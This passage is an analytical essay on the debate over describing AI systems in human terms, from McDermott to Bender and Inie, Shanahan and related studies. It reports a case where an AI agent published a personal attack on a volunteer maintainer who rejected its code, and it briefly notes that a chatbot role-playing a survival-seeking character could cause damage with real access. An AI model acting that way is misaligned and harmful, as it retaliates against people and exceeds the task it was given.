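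Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta's lawyers had brought up bedtime stories. He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time and with very little creativity. Chhabria thought this sort of harm would often make training on copyrighted books unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued presented no meaningful evidence of it.

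Chhabria has the better argument about the market. A teacher with 30 pupils may produce one novelist, who will take years to write each book and will probably buy other people's books too. Alsup could reply that copyright doesn't protect against competition from new and different books, however many there are, but that reply doesn't depend on the comparison with schoolchildren.

Neither judge's conclusion depends on how a model learns. Alsup compares models with pupils because both produce new writing after reading other people's, and Chhabria distinguishes them by how much they produce and how much effort that takes. The effect on book sales would be the same even if researchers found that models and children learn by exactly the same process, and Alsup's reading of the statute would be no weaker if they found that the two processes have nothing in common.

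## How critics want these systems described, and the replies

Critics such as Bender worry more about ordinary verbs such as "learns", "knows" and "makes things up" than about explicit comparisons, such as a judge comparing a language model to a schoolchild. Readers can see an explicit comparison and argue with it, but they overlook that these verbs also liken the model to a person.

### The program called UNDERSTAND

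The complaint dates back to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a paper making fun of bad habits in artificial intelligence research. He admitted he shared these habits, according to Paine (2009), a blog post with the same title. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", which name part of a program after what the researcher hopes it will do. The name doesn't change what the program does, and McDermott warned that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." He advised calling the loop G0034, the sort of name a computer generates automatically, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does part of what understanding involves.

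The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extends the point to the names of tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Bender traces how one such name spread, starting with the creators of the SuperGLUE benchmark, who described it as a rigorous test of language understanding. In 2021 Microsoft announced that its model had beaten the human score, and said the model "needs to understand" cause and effect to get the right answers. The press then reported that Microsoft's AI had outperformed humans at understanding natural language. None of them had argued that a high score on SuperGLUE requires understanding.

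### Eight kinds of wording

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, apply McDermott's complaint to public discussion. They object to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes, or even that it ignores something, because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. In their view, "co-write" presents a tool as a colleague, and "ChatGPT helps the students" draws attention away from the people who built the system and the people using it. They would rather ask what a system is "good for" than what it is "good at", since "good at" implies skill.

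A longer paper by Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender, published in *First Monday* in 2026, sorts such wording into eight categories. The table gives examples from *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, a summary by Glessmer, a university teacher.

| Category | Wording they object to | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | image recognition | image labeling |
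| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | the model struggles | avoid such words |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor, assistant | treat it as a tool people use |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

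Inie, Zukerman and Bender fear that describing systems in human terms leads people to trust them with tasks they weren't designed for, and to assume that a program that writes well can also give health advice. They also think it makes it less clear who is to blame for bad advice, and that some groups will suffer more than others. In June 2026, Bender and Inie published a follow-up guide, "How to talk about 'AI' without adding to the anthropomorphization", in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. It advises readers to notice humanlike descriptions, find alternatives and make a habit of using them.

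Some of the suggestions are plainly improvements. "Automatic transcription" describes what a program produces better than "speech recognition" does. Others replace one human activity with another, since people label images too. The last suggestion in the table doesn't mention anybody, although the approach is meant to make people visible. "Developers use data to set the model's weights" would mention the people involved. A humanlike word can also lose its old associations. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, but hardly anyone now thinks of a person when they hear it.

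The proposals also go further than McDermott did. He would let a researcher use the word "understand" after showing that G0034 does some of what understanding requires. Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. This is a reasonable warning about benchmarks. But if it means that no finding about a system could ever justify describing it in mental terms, it needs the arguments about meaning and intent to support it.

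### Three rewritten sentences

Bender and Inie's method would change "ChatGPT helped the students with their essays" to "The students used ChatGPT to produce parts of their essays." The new sentence makes the students responsible and raises the question of which parts they used it for. It leaves out only the suggestion that the essays got better, which may not have been true.

"Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger to claim the discount later" is harder to rewrite. A version that follows the method is "Air Canada's website displayed automatically generated text about discounts, and a passenger relied on it." This focuses on the company, as the tribunal did, but leaves out that the text answered the passenger's question, which helps explain why anyone would rely on it. Including that would make the sentence longer.

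The method works least well for agents. In early 2026 an agent submitted code to a widely used software library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Someone following the method might write, "A person used a program to publish an attack on a programmer." This rightly leads readers to ask who ran the program, but it also suggests that the operator wanted the attack, and the operator says the aim was to contribute code. Ordering an attack is a different wrong from failing to supervise a program enough, and describing only people as acting makes the two hard to tell apart.

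Careful wording matters most in law, because a statute has to specify who must do what. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends replacing phrases like "AI verifies identity" with ones that name the contractor who runs the face-matching program, the developer who trained it, the data and the threshold for a match. It would reserve "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect. It accepts that "agent", "learning" and "memory" began as technical terms with exact meanings, and objects mainly to marketers and lawmakers borrowing them.

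### Does the wording change anyone's mind?

Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of online news from 20 countries for mental verbs used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026) reports that such pairings were surprisingly rare. The most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs" (661 cases), and the most frequent with "ChatGPT" was "knows" (32). Many of these uses weren't anthropomorphic. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" is about what people should do. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing AI as a person.

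Bender and Inie would count differently, because they consider it misleading to say that AI systems need more power every year. Aune's team has the stronger argument here, since saying that a car needs gas doesn't imply that the car wants it. But a search for mental verbs misses nouns such as "hallucination" and "assistant", so humanlike wording could be much more common in the news than these figures indicate.

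Anthropomorphic terms are also increasingly common in research on language models, according to Ibrahim and Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), which examined hundreds of thousands of papers. Ibrahim and Cheng consider the assumptions behind these terms often useful but sometimes limiting. For example, people who think of a model as reasoning may assume it must do so in ordinary language, and overlook designs that don't. The wording would then mislead researchers themselves, as McDermott feared.

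*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of how such language affects the public. The researchers edited published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest videos and products, into two versions. One version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". Participants in the United States answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant's customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, whether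 safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses. They compared two hypotheses with a Bayes factor:

BF = P(data | wording has no effect) / P(data | wording has an effect)

A value well above 1 favors no effect, which ordinary significance tests can't show. Hou and colleagues found evidence that the wording had little or no immediate effect on these opinions. The opinions of a separate group of 97 people shifted substantially after they read articles warning of catastrophe, so the questions could detect a change.

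However, the warnings differed from the other texts in their claims as well as their wording, so they show only that the experiment could detect a big effect. In the main comparison, 366 people read the humanlike versions and 352 read the others. By a standard calculation, groups of this size give a four in five chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment could easily miss a smaller effect, which might still matter if people read such language every day for years, though nobody seems to have tested this.

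Two earlier experiments had similar results. In 2024 Inie, Bender and colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented products and found that humanlike wording didn't make people more likely to trust a product overall. Bender deserves credit for helping to run and publish a test that didn't support her main worry. In 2025 John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy found that calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't change how 478 people judged particular situations, though it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

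How a system looks and talks appears to matter more than how people describe it. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reviews research in which humanlike names, faces and conversational styles increased people's trust in machines. Bender and Inie also object to such design features, including the chat window and the use of "I". If trust mostly comes from these features, a company that makes its chatbot say "I'm so glad you asked" probably has more influence than a journalist who writes "ChatGPT said". Bender and Inie mention people whose delusions worsened as they used chatbots, but those people had spent a long time talking to the chatbots themselves, so their cases aren't evidence about how reporters should describe the systems.

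The weak results count against the claim that wording misleads the public, but they have no bearing on whether the wording is accurate. The case for replacing "AI verifies identity" in a statute doesn't depend on readers' opinions.

### "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?"

Bender says people often ask her this, and she has decided not to talk with anyone who won't accept her humanity as "a basic axiom of the conversation". The question led her to write about dehumanization. She defines it to include failing to see another person as fully human, acting in a way that expresses this failure or implies that the person isn't fully human, and experiencing such treatment. Being fully human includes having human rights and an inner life as much as anyone else does.

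Bender thinks comparing people with computers lowers people as well as raising computers. In a February 2026 lecture, Bender quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that those who talk about machines as if they were people soon talk about people as if they were machines. Dijkstra's example was texts about computer-assisted learning. He thought they reduced education to training reflexes, as Pavlov did with his dog, and that such reflexes were only a tiny part even of being a dog.

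Her moral point is sound. People don't have to prove they have an inner life before others treat them as people, and she doesn't owe a debate to anyone who demands that she prove hers. People have often denied that others have a full inner life to justify mistreating them.

But the retort doesn't always deny anyone's humanity. One version starts by accepting that people mean what they say, even though a scientist could describe a person talking as a network of cells that fire with certain probabilities. The person still means something when the description leaves meaning out, so a similar description of a language model can't by itself show that the model means nothing. Refusing to discuss this version leaves a reasonable objection unanswered. However, the objection applies only to arguments based on how the model works. Bender and Koller argue from what the training data lack, and people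 get a great deal that those data don't contain.

How people produce language is a separate, factual question. They do predict words when they listen. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard showed that the brain responds differently when a sentence has an absurd last word, such as "He spread the warm bread with socks." People also say some things almost automatically, such as "You too" when a waiter says "Enjoy your meal."

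But speakers often have something to say before they have the words for it. In a 1966 experiment, Roger Brown and David McNeill read students definitions of rare words such as "sextant". Students who felt the word was on the tip of their tongue could often guess its first letter or number of syllables. They had the meaning but couldn't recall the full form, whereas the octopus on the telegraph cable has only the form. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can barely produce or follow a sentence but can still do arithmetic, so human thought can't consist only of predicting words. However, the rhyming couplet experiment showed that a language model can also select a later word and lead up to it, so working ahead isn't unique to people.

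Whether people speak mainly by predicting words has no bearing on anyone's rights. If researchers found that they do, people would still have an inner life, and it would still be wrong to treat them as machines.

### Why many people keep the mental words

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in 1979 that we may ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person. Suppose a scheduling program has the wrong date for a meeting. We can infer from "It thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" that the program will book a train for Tuesday morning, decline a lunch invitation for that day, and change both if someone corrects the date. Without "thinks", we would have to list all this. Dennett's intentional stance is a general defense of such language, but McCarthy's test is useful because we can apply it to one word at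 a time. "It's sorry about the mistake" suggests that the program will be more careful next time, so that sentence is misleading if it won't be, even when "thinks" is appropriate.

Bender and Inie could reply that this shorthand is safe for experts, who know which predictions will fail, and risky for everyone else. Companies may also benefit from the confusion. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They argue that words such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" have both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one. A company can therefore advertise an "agent" and, if anyone objects that it isn't responsible for anything, reply that the word only means software that chooses actions.

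The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has tried to keep using words like "believes" and "wants" for these systems without misleading people. In a 2022 paper he pointed out that when we ask a friend which country is south of Rwanda, we are asking about Africa, but when we give a bare language model the same question, we are asking which words are likely to come next in text of that kind. A year later, in "Role play with large language models", Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed treating a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes or wants, as we do with Hamlet, without saying the same of the system.

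Shanahan and colleagues also note a limit to comparing a chatbot with a human actor. In twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions until somebody guesses it. If a chatbot plays and the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, so it need not have had one object in mind. They suggest thinking of the chatbot as holding many possible characters at once and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

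Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea of role play to false statements. A chatbot trained before the 2022 World Cup final will name France as the champions every time, as an honest person with outdated information would. A chatbot that is making up a reference will tend to produce a different one each time. A user can check this by asking repeatedly, so the distinction between an honest error and an invention is useful even if the chatbot itself can be neither honest nor dishonest. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account could do real damage even if it is only playing a character who wants to survive.

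The role-play account works less well for current chatbots than for the models of 2023. Developers now train a chatbot to keep much the same character in every conversation. Unlike an actor, who stops being Hamlet when the play ends, a chatbot has no life offstage where it drops the part. If the character has the same knowledge and pursues the same goals wherever the system runs, it is harder to say what calling it a role adds. The phrase "role play" also comes from human life, where people who play a part normally know they are doing so.

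### Denying abilities because they aren't human

People can also be too reluctant to credit a machine with an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish a system's performance on a test from its competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. For example, a student who knows the material may fail because she is nervous. Researchers readily suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, but they seldom suspect that it has the ability when it fails.

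In one of Millière and Rathkopf's examples, researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. The models often did worse on this question than on a test like BabyLM's, which only compares the two sentences' probabilities. Answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill that some models lacked. In another example, people beat language models at complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

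This reasoning could excuse any failure, because a defender can always suggest that something got in the way. Lampinen avoided this problem by identifying the obstacle, removing it and measuring the improvement. If a defender can't do that, we should take the failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't perform the task the way people do. A network that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a program that has only stored the answers to a million sums can't. Bender and Inie's remark about flawless performance is right about the stored-sums program, which is like Maudlin's lookup table, but it may be wrong about the network.

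### Is "extruding machine" any more neutral?

According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026 that she hadn't meant "stochastic parrot" as an insult. "Synthetic text extruding machine" is harder to defend as neutral, since the book that promotes it also offers "mathy maths". By McDermott's standard, the name has the same fault as UNDERSTAND because it describes what the program does before anyone has investigated, though it is dismissive rather than hopeful. A researcher who named a loop EXTRUDE would be just as likely to overlook evidence that it did something more.

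Plainer alternatives have the same problem to a lesser degree. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* recommends saying that such systems are "crunching numbers", but admits that this is also a metaphor. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni think that even "language model" has a double meaning.

The best defense of "extruding" is that it is obviously a metaphor, whereas "learns" and "remembers" are so familiar that readers may not notice these words compare a program to a person. An unfamiliar word can make readers ask what they have been assuming. That is a good reason to use "extruding" in an argument, where readers can reply, but not to make it the ordinary name for these systems, because a word soon loses that effect once everyone uses it.
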